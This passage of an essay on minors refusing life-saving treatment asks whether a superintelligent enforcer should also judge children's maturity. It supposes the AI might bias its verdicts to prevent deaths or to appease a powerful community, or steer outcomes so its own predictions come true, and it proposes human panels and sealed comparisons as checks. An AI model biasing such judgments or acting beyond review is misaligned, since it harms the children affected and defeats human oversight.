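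Even a fair assessor will make mistakes. Suppose a hundred 15-year-olds refuse a treatment that would save their lives, and twenty would later be glad if a court overruled them. If the law let no one under eighteen refuse, all hundred would be treated and the other eighty would go on resenting it. If the law instead used a test that judged nine out of ten in each group correctly, it would respect the refusals of 72 of the eighty, and two of the twenty who would have been glad of treatment would also die.

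The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that even a very good test would trade some lives for the freedom of a larger number of people. How bad that trade is depends on how long the unwanted treatment lasts. It may be reasonable to make a fifteen-year-old accept a week of transfusions to avoid those two deaths, but much less reasonable to make a seventeen-year-old endure a year of painful treatment with a small chance of success.

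The law could combine the two methods. Everyone would be free to choose at eighteen, and an assessment could only make that freedom begin earlier. Nobody could then use an assessment to deny an adult that freedom. Life extension makes that danger more serious. If most people were several centuries old, they might see a twenty-five-year-old the way people now see a six-year-old, and decide that she couldn't know her own mind until she was ninety. The son, who is twenty-six, would then have to ask permission to refuse the treatment or take it.

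### If the enforcer is also the assessor

When A.C. was in hospital, psychiatrists assessed her, a child protection agency asked for the order, a judge made it, and doctors carried it out. Higher courts later reviewed the judge's decision, and academics published criticism of the result. In the Netherlands, a doctor who wants to help someone aged twelve or over to die must consult an independent doctor, and a committee reviews the death. The committee for younger children has four doctors, a lawyer and an ethicist. Having several people involved means that one can notice a mistake another has made.

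A single superintelligence could do all of their jobs. It would probably understand a child better than any psychiatrist does, and it could talk to her every day for a year. But it would also be deciding whether to apply a universal rule that it had made itself. If it was built to prevent deaths, it might judge nearly every child who refused treatment to be immature, and if it wanted to keep the peace with a powerful community, it might judge that community's children to be unusually mature. Nobody else could examine the child with equal skill to check its answer.

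The enforcer might also predict what a child would want at twenty-five and act on that without waiting for her to grow up. It should not rely on even an accurate prediction to decide whether she may die, because it controls much of what will happen to her before then and could make whichever prediction it made come true.

It would be safer to divide the work between the enforcer and a small panel of people. The enforcer could explain the treatment to the child, make sure she had time to talk to people who disagreed with one another, and protect her from threats. The panel would then decide whether she was able to choose. It should include at least one person from her own community, one who had left it, and one who had no connection with it. If the members disagreed, she would have the treatment and could ask again in six months. In an emergency, doctors would treat her before the panel decided,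 because death can't be reversed.

The panel could first judge a child's reasoning without knowing her choice, so that members would be less tempted to call her immature because of what she wants. She would explain why someone might accept the treatment and why someone might refuse it, and the members would record their view before learning which she preferred. Many children would reveal their preference, and a panel member from the child's community might guess it anyway. Even so, members would find it harder to judge a child immature if she had explained both sides well.

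The panel would probably make more mistakes than a superintelligence that was honest and had no goals of its own in the matter. People would have to decide whether they were sure enough of that honesty to do without the panel. They could get some evidence by having the enforcer assess the same children, keeping its answers sealed until the panel had voted, and publishing how often the two disagreed. If the enforcer regularly judged children from one community less mature than the panel did, its builders or the communities could ask why, but only the enforcer could act on the answer.
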